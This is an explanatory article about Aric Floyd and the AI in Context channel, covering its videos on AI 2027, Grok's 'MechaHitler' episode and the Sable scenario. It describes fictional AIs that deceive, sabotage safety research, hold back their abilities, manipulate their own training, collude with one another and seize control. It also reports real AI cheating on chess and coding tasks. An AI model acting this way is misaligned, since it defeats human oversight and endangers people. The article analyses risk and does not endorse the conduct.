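# Aric Floyd and the AI in Context channel: presenting superintelligence scenarios on YouTube

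## Who is Aric Floyd, and why did 80,000 Hours start AI in Context?

Aric Floyd is the host and one of the main scriptwriters of AI in Context, a YouTube channel that makes long, documentary-style videos about advanced artificial intelligence and its dangers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours launched the channel on 9 July 2025 and runs it. Floyd's best-known work is the channel's first long video, "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence", a 34-minute retelling of AI 2027. AI 2027 is a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, that describes month by month how AI might surpass humans. The video had passed 10 million views by March 2026.

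Floyd came to the job from acting and from AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. According to his entry in 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, he joined in 2025, having worked as a film and television actor in Los Angeles while on "perpetual leave" from a physics degree at Stanford University. In between, he worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR's undated staff page, *Aric Floyd*, lists him in operations, where he helped to explain its work to outsiders. Before that he taught at the Atlas Fellowship, a selective programme for teenagers interested in global problems. He therefore already knew the subject when 80,000 Hours hired him. Chana Messinger, who heads the charity's video team, credits part of the channel's early success to Floyd's deep understanding of the topics and to his having "genuinely formed his own takes"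 (*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, 2025).

The videos use a few technical terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Transformative AI, the phrase 80,000 Hours often uses for the channel's subject, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This matters more as systems become more capable, because people may be unable to correct or stop a system that can outthink them.

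An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AGI could come by 2029. These forecasts change quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) says he recorded a video about why many experts' timelines had lengthened over the previous year, but found that opinion had begun to swing back before he could publish it.

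### A careers charity narrows its focus

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its founders, Benjamin Todd and the philosopher Will MacAskill, came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money. The charity publishes career advice, interviews experts on a podcast, runs a job board, advises people one to one and finds candidates for employers. It had grown to 50 staff by about the start of 2026, according to its *Half-year update*.

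Risks from AI had headed 80,000 Hours' list of world problems since 2016, but the charity also put effort into others, such as biosecurity and nuclear security. 80,000 Hours and its chief executive Niel Bowerman (2025) announced a change on 20 March in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. They called it plausible that the leading AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, and said that the charity would now put its proactive effort into helping people "work on safely navigating the transition to a world with AGI".

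80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) sets out the charity's reasoning in more detail. It argues that AGI might come much sooner than most of the staff would have guessed five years earlier, and that people can still influence how it goes before laws and norms settle. It also argues that an organisation that already steers people into careers is well placed to bring more of them into that work while there is time. One of the charity's goals for 2025 was to use its podcast and video programme to help people understand the main debates about AI and to dispel misconceptions.

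The charity acknowledged that it would do little or no new research into careers outside AI, and less to build up effective altruism in general, leaving those areas more neglected. It called the change a bet that might not succeed. Through January 2026 its page referred to AGI "by 2030"; the wording is now "within the next decade". In a note on the page, 80,000 Hours gives AGI a higher probability of arriving between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, with both probabilities below 50%. The argument for the change still mostly holds, since it depends on AGI being plausible soon rather than in a particular year, but it is a little less urgent than when the channel began.

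In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours says it decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, well before it announced its shift to AGI. It gives as reasons that its marketing team had made some successful videos on pressing problems and that audiences in general were moving from text to video. Messinger, a former mathematics teacher who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, started as head of video in February 2025 and brought in Floyd. The shift to AGI then determined the new programme's subject.

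80,000 Hours soon also had a financial reason to make videos. It had spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsoring other people's YouTube channels. An internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as the charity wanted, so 80,000 Hours decided to cut them back and invest in its own content, starting with video.

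### What the channel is for

The formal plan in that review is for "personality-driven" videos about AI risk that cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. Floyd and Messinger introduced the channel in July 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Their post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, described the aim more loosely, saying the channel would "inform, entertain, and energize" through long videos on YouTube and short ones on Instagram and TikTok.

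They made the channel for thoughtful people who have followed AI lightly, perhaps since ChatGPT came out, and haven't decided what to think. They wanted to show these viewers that ChatGPT was one point on a longer trend, and to offer a framework for judging where the trend leads. They were frank that they hoped this framework would displace other views, including that AI is all hype, that a narrower set of ethical problems is the whole story, and that companies should build AI as fast as they can. AI in Context therefore has a position, and Floyd speaks for it as presenter. On 80,000 Hours' *Our videos* page, he makes a friendlier pitch ("AI is now everyone's problem. Let me catch you up.") and promises to cover the upsides along with the risks.

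This broad audience is somewhat at odds with the purpose of a careers charity, which needs a fairly small number of able people to change jobs. But *Expression of interest*, 80,000 Hours' call for freelancers, says that many people in the charity's target audience learn about things that matter to them mainly through video. It also sets a second aim that does not depend on anyone's career, which is to change the public conversation about transformative AI because far too few people are having it.

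For the first video, Messinger and Floyd wanted viewers to come away with four points:

- Superintelligence is plausible.
- It might be coming soon.
- It might determine much of how the coming years and decades play out.
- It is not on track to go well.

A viewer could accept all four of these points while rejecting AI 2027's dates, its account of US–Chinese rivalry and its endings. The last point is the most important and also the hardest to draw from a scenario, because a story in which things go badly shows how that could happen but not how likely it is.

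Messinger and Floyd chose to begin with a story because a new channel has no reputation. They thought a video called something like "Why AI might pose an existential risk" (a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) would work best on people who already trusted the speaker. A gripping story gives strangers a reason to keep watching before they have decided whether to trust the person telling it.

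One commenter on the launch post argued the opposite, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract model that states its assumptions and the alternatives, since the audience can check the model's reasoning. Both views may be right, because they concern different kinds of trust. People will follow a story without believing it, and the first video had to win their attention first. But the commenter has a point about whether viewers should then believe the story, because a scenario tends to obscure the places where events could have gone differently. The team seems to have had a similar concern, and set out a full argument for existential risk in its third video.

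### How a video gets made

Messinger says the first video took about nine weeks to produce and the second about eleven. Her week-by-week calendar covers thirteen weeks, starting with a rest after the previous launch. The team then picks a topic from a running document that lists dozens. It looks for stories that can convey a technical point and tends not to choose pure explainers.

Scripting takes three to four weeks and is the bottleneck. A script needs solid research, a strong opening, and a storyline that incorporates technical material. Writing for both of the first two videos continued until the last minute, which led to reshoots and extra voiceover, so the team experimented with a much longer writing period for the third. Taking longer fits poorly with the channel's own message. When asked how AI timelines affect the work, Messinger replied that, because she puts weight on short timelines,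 anything slower than an average of three months per video "seems bad". By May 2026, about ten months after launch, the channel had published three videos.

That spring, 80,000 Hours advertised contract and full-time versions of a writing job on its video team. *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* sought a writer to work alongside Floyd for three or four hours a day, three or four weeks each quarter. It likened the arrangement to pair programming, in which two programmers work on the same code together. It said Floyd writes best with someone who knows the script well beside him or on a call. The partner would redraft weak sections, find sources and ask what the viewer will be thinking at a given moment. The full-time version, *Open Position on the Video Team*, added fact-checking and reading drafts for places where a viewer would get confused or click away.

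Colleagues, outside volunteers and technical advisers comment on the script, and the team gets sign-off from advisers before launch. This should catch factual errors, but it is probably less good at catching a doubtful premise, because many of these readers work for a charity that has staked its strategy on AGI. Alex Lawsen, a technical adviser on the third video, also sits on the charity's board.

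Filming takes two or three days in a rented studio, with a professional crew and cinema cameras. Interviews happen separately, often by video call. Editing and other pre-launch work take about another four and a half weeks. A single round of feedback can bring over 200 comments, on anything from a cut that feels too quick to whether to reshoot a section.

The videos look more like films than like most YouTube videos. The team had in mind something closer to the explainers of the news site Vox, but Phoebe Brooks, who produced and edited the first video, had directed short films, music videos and commercials, and Floyd had a background in acting. Their experience made the result "cinematic", which Messinger calls "kind of a lucky accident". She now ranks this style among the things that matter most, alongside the choice of topic.

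After releasing a video, the team uses YouTube's built-in testing feature to show different viewers different titles and thumbnails (the still image a viewer sees before clicking), and keeps whichever does better. Messinger describes this testing as crucial to the first video. The team tries dozens of thumbnails for each video and makes most of them after launch, because it has found it can't predict which will do best. Each test runs for about six hours, since the results at three hours can still change a lot. The team usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times to tell their effects apart. Large text does well and, more surprisingly, so do graphs, while Floyd's face helps only sometimes.

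### What Floyd does and what others do

The charity's website calls AI in Context "Aric's channel", and Floyd is the only person most viewers will connect with it. He presents the videos, conducts interviews, writes scripts, and helps with research, outreach and title testing. For the third video, he interviewed Nate Soares, co-author of the book it is based on, for five hours. Floyd is an Associate Video Producer and reports to Messinger, who leads the team. Brooks leads editing and production. Sage Bergerson, who joined after the first two videos, runs operations, and contractors do much of the camera, graphics and animation work.

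The videos are evidence of what Floyd himself thinks, since he helps to write them and, on Messinger's account, holds considered views of his own. But each script also passes through a team, its advisers and an employer with a declared strategy, and Floyd's part in the writing varies. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for a senior operations job, lists Floyd as "one of" the primary scriptwriters and Brooks as creative lead on the video then in production. It also describes plans that would make the channel less dependent on any one person: a second channel with similar content, an online community for viewers, and wider distribution abroad, including on the Chinese platforms Bilibili and WeChat.

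## How does "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" tell the AI 2027 scenario?

Floyd retells *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a long report with about a hundred notes and several research supplements. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each step what would most plausibly happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it livelier.

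The video runs about 34 minutes, and the story itself, including Floyd's asides, takes up about two-thirds of that. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, which introduced the video to newsletter subscribers, gives the length as 40 minutes, but that seems to be a rough figure. In the chapter list on Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the last chapter starts at 33:30, and Luisa Rodriguez later played the whole soundtrack on the 80,000 Hours podcast in just under 35 minutes.

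### The forecaster and the world of 2025

Floyd begins with the report's first claim, that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. He then cites Kokotajlo's track record as a reason to listen to him. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario that anticipated the rise of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Floyd calls him "very early and very right", according to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*.

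Kokotajlo and his co-authors are more modest, writing that the 2021 scenario "got many things wrong", though they consider it surprisingly successful overall. They think their forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. Later in the story, they have to guess at the strategy of AIs more capable than people, which they compare to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Kokotajlo's record is therefore a good reason to take the first half of the story seriously, but it lends less support to the second half.

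Before the story starts, Floyd describes the AI industry of summer 2025. He separates narrow products, which he likens to calculators or Google Maps, from AGI, a system that a company could hire as it would a person. Few companies are seriously trying to build AGI, he says, partly because it takes about 10% of the world's supply of the most advanced chips. Their method is to give more data and computing power to the transformer, a software design from 2017. Floyd uses blocks to compare the computing power behind OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, and jokes that he doesn't have enough blocks for the next model.

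### OpenBrain and its agents

The central company is OpenBrain, a fictional stand-in for whichever AI developer is in the lead. It builds a series of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The early ones are like eager interns who are sometimes "shockingly incompetent". Floyd says this prediction has already come true, since OpenAI and Anthropic released their first agents in May 2025. His dating isn't quite right, because the report came out in April and already mentions an earlier agent called Operator.

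From Agent-1 onwards, OpenBrain builds its systems mainly to speed up AI research. The table gives the report's figures for how much faster the company improves its algorithms with each system's help.

| System | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress | Whose goals does it pursue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | Mostly its developers', though it often flatters them |
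| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Mostly its developers', with some flattery |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Its own to some extent, without treating people as opponents |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Its own, and it schemes against OpenBrain |

In the R&D feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Floyd compares it to March 2020, when Covid infections were doubling every three days and the numbers still shocked people. The comparison conveys the surprise well, but the scenario is more extreme than an epidemic with a fixed doubling time because each new agent makes the next improvement arrive sooner.

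AI 2027 expresses the speed-up as an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain does in one week what would have taken a week and a half without AI. By June 2027 the multiplier is 10, so a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

But the multiplier applies only to algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growing computing power, which OpenBrain's agents do not speed up. Averaging 10 for algorithms and 1 for computing power gives 5.5, or about 5, so a year of overall progress takes about ten weeks. Research also cannot continue at such a pace indefinitely. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that normally halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the research reached diminishing returns and physical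 limits.

Floyd leaves most of this out. He says that OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human engineers working at 30 times normal speed. He doesn't add that this workforce makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour, so a viewer could easily imagine a speed-up in the thousands. He also says that under Agent-4 a year's progress takes a week, without mentioning that the figure covers only algorithms.

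Floyd also makes 2026 somewhat more dramatic than AI 2027 does, though the plot stays the same. In the video, the public never sees the full Agent-1. In the report, OpenBrain releases it in early 2026 and only starts withholding its best model with Agent-2, about a year later. In the video, companies use a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, to replace people in almost any job done on a computer, and there are major protests across the US. For late 2026, AI 2027 describes turmoil among junior software engineers, some new jobs as well as lost ones, and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington.

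### The rivalry with China

In mid-2026 China's leader commits to a national AI push and starts to nationalise the research. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, China could run the model itself. The agencies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The US government puts military personnel on OpenBrain's security team and retaliates with a cyberattack that does little damage.

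In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that such a theft was "quite plausible". When she said that some people would find it "spy movie-y", he replied that security experts he had talked to, inside and outside the companies, thought it very hard to keep Chinese intelligence out. He added that the companies don't take some precautions, such as stopping research teams from talking to each other, because these would slow them down. This evidence is second-hand, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that nobody had surveyed the companies' staff.

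The rivalry matters to the plot mainly because it makes slowing down look like a disadvantage in every later decision. Floyd tells viewers that the problem is how competition works when the stakes are this high, not that one country is evil.

### How Agent-4 turns against its makers

Floyd prepares for this turn by explaining chain of thought. Today's models reason partly in readable text, so developers can check how they reach a conclusion. In the scenario, Agent-3 reasons in dense strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese" and estimates that it could carry over 1,000 times more information than text. Neuralese makes Agent-3 more capable and harder to monitor.

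Much of the scenario depends on this assumption. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Floyd explains the trade-off clearly, but he doesn't say that the forecast could be wrong about neuralese.

Agent-3 then learns to deceive. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a little to be honest. Where answers can't be checked, the training rewards statements that look honest, whether or not they are. The safety team sees fewer lies over time but can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

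Floyd calls this one of the most grounded parts of the story. He mentions AI systems that hacked a computer to win at chess, and others that cheated on coding tasks and learned to hide the cheating after their developers penalised it. These examples support the account of Agent-3 but are weaker evidence for the account of Agent-4, which has lasting aims of its own and knowingly works against people to achieve them. "AI 2027" says that the research literature has no consensus about what goals such a system would have, and that it adopts one hypothesis for concreteness.

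Floyd compares Agent-2 to Leslie Knope, the relentlessly earnest official in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, and Agent-3 to a company that has learned to maximise profit and starts cutting corners. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from humanity's and deliberately misleads people. When OpenBrain asks it to build Agent-5, it plans to make that successor loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence against Agent-4, but not proof. Floyd doesn't say what the evidence is, but the report does. If Agent-4 were doing its best, adding random noise to its internal workings should make its work worse, but on some safety research tasks the work gets better, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Tools that monitor its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, but these tools are prone to false alarms.

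A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of ten company executives and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Agent-4 now does almost all of OpenBrain's research, and China is two months behind. Floyd asks viewers to pause the video and think about what they would do.

### Two endings

In the race ending, which AI 2027 presents as the most plausible continuation, the committee votes six to four to keep going. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is far better than the top human experts in nearly every field, including persuasion. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust with profitable inventions and cures for diseases, and the government and military come to depend on it.

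By 2028 Agent-5 is secretly cooperating with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The two systems stoke the arms race so that people will hand over more power, then arrange a peace treaty. Under the treaty, both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, and so give up control for good. Consensus-1 takes over resources for its own purposes, without any particular wish to harm anyone, and humanity dies out because people are in the way. Floyd says this "brutal indifference" is one of the things that affect him most about the ending.

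In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to stop. OpenBrain isolates Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers, confirms the sabotage and goes back to older systems. It then builds a new series, beginning with Safer-1, that reasons only in English so people can check it. The president uses emergency powers to merge the American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain half the world's computing power for AI. By 2028 Safer-4 is much smarter than any human, shares human goals and helps negotiate a real peace with China. Fusion power, cures for many diseases and a universal basic income follow.

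But the same committee of ten still controls Safer-4, and through it most of the world's resources. Floyd finds this one of the scariest things in the scenario. The danger differs from the extinction in the race ending because here the AI does exactly what its owners want.

The two endings are not equally likely, and AI 2027 does not recommend the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the team wrote the race ending first, then looked for the smallest change that could plausibly lead to an acceptable result. He called the slowdown path "incredibly terrifying" and said it depicts humanity "getting quite lucky". The video includes a similar remark about luck, but spends less than two and a half minutes on the slowdown ending and four on the race ending. Viewers may well think that a single committee vote could decide the outcome.

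### What Floyd thinks of it

The last quarter of the video is mostly commentary by Floyd and his guests. Floyd considers it "very unlikely that things play out exactly as the authors depicted", but sees the same dynamics beginning in the real world, including increasingly powerful technology and an escalating race. He calls the scenario "not prophecy" and adds that "its plausibility should give us pause". In the video's description, he calls loss of control, racing and concentration of power "all concerningly plausible".

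He then plays several experts' objections. One considers the slowdown ending a "fantasy story" because OpenBrain solves alignment so easily. Another argues that the public would accept neither ending, so either one would require democratic influence to collapse. A third has heard for 12 to 15 years that AGI is just around the corner and expects it to take at least another decade. Another objection is that AI might take longer to get from automating research engineers to being radically superhuman, with 2031 as a rough guess.

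Floyd replies that none of these people doubts that a "wild future" is coming, and that they disagree only about whether today's kindergarteners will finish college first. This fairly answers the objections about speed, but not the other two. The hopeful ending becomes less likely at any speed if alignment is harder than AI 2027 assumes, and the race ending becomes less likely if voters can force a change of course. Floyd also chose the experts, and his summary would not have fitted someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or centuries away. He does quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who says that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction is a sign of "total unseriousness". She argues that even many sceptical experts think people may build it within a decade or two.

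Floyd gives no date of his own for AGI, saying only that it "could be here soon" and that "we have less time than you might think". His boldest claim is that there seems to be "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge that needs to be solved" along the way. But the scenario includes major discoveries, such as neuralese, and Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects further "paradigm shifts" on the way to superintelligence. He expects AIs to make them once companies have automated research. Someone who doubts that today's methods can automate research has no reason to accept Floyd's claim.

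His other two takeaways are that the world should not expect to be ready by default, and that AGI is also about jobs, geopolitics and power. The video closes with advice on getting involved.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

The title *AI 2027* misled many people about what its authors expected. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. (A median is the date a forecaster thinks is as likely to be too early as too late.) In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

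Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved to 2028 by the time the video came out. The video's description links to his announcement, but the story keeps its original dates. By September 2025 he had moved to 2029, partly because a METR study found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

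The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a milestone before AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen AI improve at coding faster than they expected.

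In August the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again and estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. One of its new methods starts from Kokotajlo's estimate that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working unaided. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The result is very sensitive to the starting estimates, which are based partly on surveys of AI company staff, who may overrate their own tools.

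The authors also graded the story's events, and they now consider the "China Wakes Up" chapter more of a miss because there is no sign that China has merged its AI projects. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, as the actual gap was about seven. So far the scenario has been more accurate about technology than about politics, though its endings depend on both.

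In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the plan it had declined to offer with *AI 2027* in 2025. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the project's view as "people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, one company gives up a few months' lead on its own and then resumes the race.

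Such an agreement would have to work between governments that don't trust each other. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2025 that each side would need to track most of the other's AI chips, and ideally to check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. He said this check needed more research. One reader of the plan objected that it seems to assume political leaders will see AI much as AI safety researchers do by 2028.

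The feedback loop at the centre of the story may also be starting. In its August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was beginning to make a noticeable difference to the pace of AI progress. METR, an outside evaluator, has also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The scenario's multiplier compares the speed of algorithmic research with and without AI's help at a single moment, so it differs from a measurement of how fast a company's models are improving. If AI assistance alone doubled a company's overall pace, the multiplier would have to be 3, because the scenario assumes that algorithms account for half of progress, and the average of 3 for algorithms and 1 for everything else is 2. Models can also improve faster for other reasons, such as more computing power, so a faster pace alone doesn't show that the loop is at work.

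## What do the later videos argue, and what do they ask viewers to do?

For the channel's second long video, Floyd and his colleagues chose a real event, the day in July 2025 when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler. "If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one" came out on 2 October 2025. Messinger and Floyd (2025) announced it in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*. They wanted to find out whether they could write a successful story themselves, since others had written *AI 2027*. They also saw the episode as "an excuse" to discuss larger subjects, including loss of control, concentration of power and race dynamics.

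### What Grok did on 8 July 2025

According to the transcript of 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, the trouble began at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July, when Grok started receiving instructions that xAI had not meant to use. By the next morning in Europe, it was answering Polish users' political questions with obscene abuse. Later that day, a fake account with a Jewish-sounding surname celebrated the deaths of white children. When users asked Grok about the post, it linked the surname to "extreme leftist hate".

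Other people then competed to see what they could get Grok to write. It recommended Hitler to deal with the problem, denied the Holocaust, wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator, and suggested how to break into his home. It also called itself MechaHitler, a name a user had taken from a video game. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the instructions went live.

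NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) supports the main points. It describes the name, the posts about the fake account's message, the later deletion of many posts, and Grok's later claim that its use of the name was "pure satire". NPR published this on 9 July, before xAI had explained anything, so it is good evidence of what Grok wrote but not of why.

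### An accident close to what xAI wanted

The explanation depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user speaks to it. Floyd presents this as the last and cheapest place to change a chatbot's behaviour. A company first trains a model to predict text, then trains it further to act as an assistant with a particular personality. Redoing either stage takes time and money. Rewriting the system prompt is easy, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, and the results can be hard to predict.

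xAI had already got into trouble this way. In February 2025 a change to the prompt briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't absorbed its culture. In May, Grok began raising attacks on white South African farmers in unrelated conversations. The video mentions a reply about baseball, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* has the details. A baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them before moving on to South Africa.

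By 7 July xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. That night an old, shelved prompt also went live. In a statement quoted in the video, xAI said a change "triggered an unintended action" that added new instructions, including "You are maximally based and truth-seeking AI". ("Based" is slang for saying what you think regardless of who objects.) Floyd later refers to "misclicks", which doesn't quite match xAI's account, because someone seems to have changed the code on purpose and set off something else by accident.

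The team's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum calls the accidental prompt "surprisingly similar to the intended one" (AI in Context). The similarity is probably the most revealing detail in the story, because xAI had spent months trying to give Grok something like the attitude those instructions describe, even though it didn't mean to use them that night.

The evidence that it was an accident comes mainly from xAI. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz starts from an upgrade Musk announced on 4 July, and treats a third and worse scandal as a sign of intent. Floyd says nobody intended Grok to become a neo-Nazi. Both can be partly right, since a company may want a provocative chatbot and still be appalled by the one it gets. In a preview shown in Explainable's *AI in Context Video #2 Official Launch Watch Party* (2025), Floyd and Messinger list Musk's hatred of "wokeness",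 his hurry to catch up, a mistake and trolls as possible causes, and conclude that it was all of them.

### From one chatbot to the AI race

Floyd thinks the deeper cause was xAI's haste. The company built a supercomputer in 122 days and caught up with the leading developers within two years. But at the time of the meltdown it had published no safety research and had, as far as Floyd could tell, two dedicated safety researchers. It launched its next model, Grok 4, that same week. Floyd gives xAI credit for publishing safety tests in August, though these showed that Grok 4, without proper safeguards, could help someone make a biological weapon.

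Floyd spends a chapter on Musk's past. In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". He pledged $10 million to AI safety research in 2015 and then co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Floyd believes Musk still takes the danger seriously and says he can't reconcile that with how xAI behaves. This history makes the video's point about race dynamics more persuasive, because Musk shared many of Floyd's worries and still ended up running a company that Floyd considers reckless.

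Floyd calls MechaHitler a "warning shot". He says that more powerful systems may arrive soon and that developers can't reliably control even the present ones. In the video, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that companies grow AIs instead of crafting them, and so don't understand what training produces. Competition encourages each company to cut corners because its rivals do. A week after the meltdown, the US military announced contracts with four AI companies, including xAI.

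The incident is strong evidence of carelessness, because a leading company changed its chatbot's behaviour by accident, took most of a day to stop it and didn't know the cause. It is much weaker evidence for loss of control as *AI 2027* describes it, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI. Grok followed bad instructions and went along with trolls, and it stopped when xAI switched off its replies. Messinger and Floyd accept in *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?* that xAI could fix the problem quickly, but argue that later failures may be harder to patch. That is plausible, but to get from an offensive chatbot to a catastrophe, they also need an argument about what a much more capable AI would do.

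### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The third video, "The AI book that's freaking out national security advisors", came out in March 2026 and presents a whole argument for existential risk from loss of control. AI in Context explained that the team felt it had been "circling around the central message" and wanted to go through such an argument at least once. It used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

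80,000 Hours summarises the book's thesis in its introduction to an interview with Max Harms, who works with both authors. The thesis is that if people build something vastly smarter than themselves, and its goals conflict with theirs, it will probably cause human extinction. Harms thinks misalignment will happen by default, and uses evolution to explain why. Evolution shaped people to reproduce by making sex pleasurable, but people then invented birth control, which lets them have sex without reproducing. They understand that this defeats evolution's "purpose" and don't care. In the same way, an AI might understand what its developers wanted and still pursue something else. Harms adds that training often rewards AIs for acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

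Soares and Yudkowsky therefore want a worldwide freeze. In a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, Soares discussed whether the US, China and others could agree to one.

Much of the disagreement is about the comparison with evolution. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page of further resources for viewers, links to essays by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope that reject the comparison. Unlike evolution, AI developers can test what they have made, change their methods and train it again. Soares would reply that testing is of limited use when nobody understands what is inside the model. An AI could also have somewhat wrong goals without killing everyone, so the argument also depends on showing that small errors would be fatal in something so powerful.

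### A Sable closer to today's models

The book includes a story about Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, the fictional company that made it. The story involves a global pandemic and ends in human extinction. Floyd's team made several changes when retelling it and lists them in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In the book, Sable is a single mind that runs on 200,000 chips and performs better with more of them. It reasons in neuralese, the unreadable strings of numbers that also appear in *AI 2027*. During one 16-hour run it has over a trillion thoughts. If each were worth a single word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all. Sable also interferes with its own training. It knows that Galvanic will adjust it according to its answers to maths problems, so while solving them it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants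 its later versions to have. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back to avoid attention.

In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. The team made some of these choices for simplicity, because it had about 40 minutes to cover both the story and the book's arguments. The team also wanted Sable to resemble a scaled-up version of current AI systems, to show that a dangerous situation might not require any major new design.

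This avoids a weakness of the first video, whose story depended heavily on neuralese, but it makes Sable easier to catch. In the book, one of Galvanic's alarms fails because Sable's thoughts have developed into something like a new language. An AI that thinks in ordinary words leaves a record that people can read, so the retelling needs another reason why nobody stops it in time. A company could also refuse to let an AI retrain itself, but it would have a harder time preventing the indirect influence Sable has in the book.

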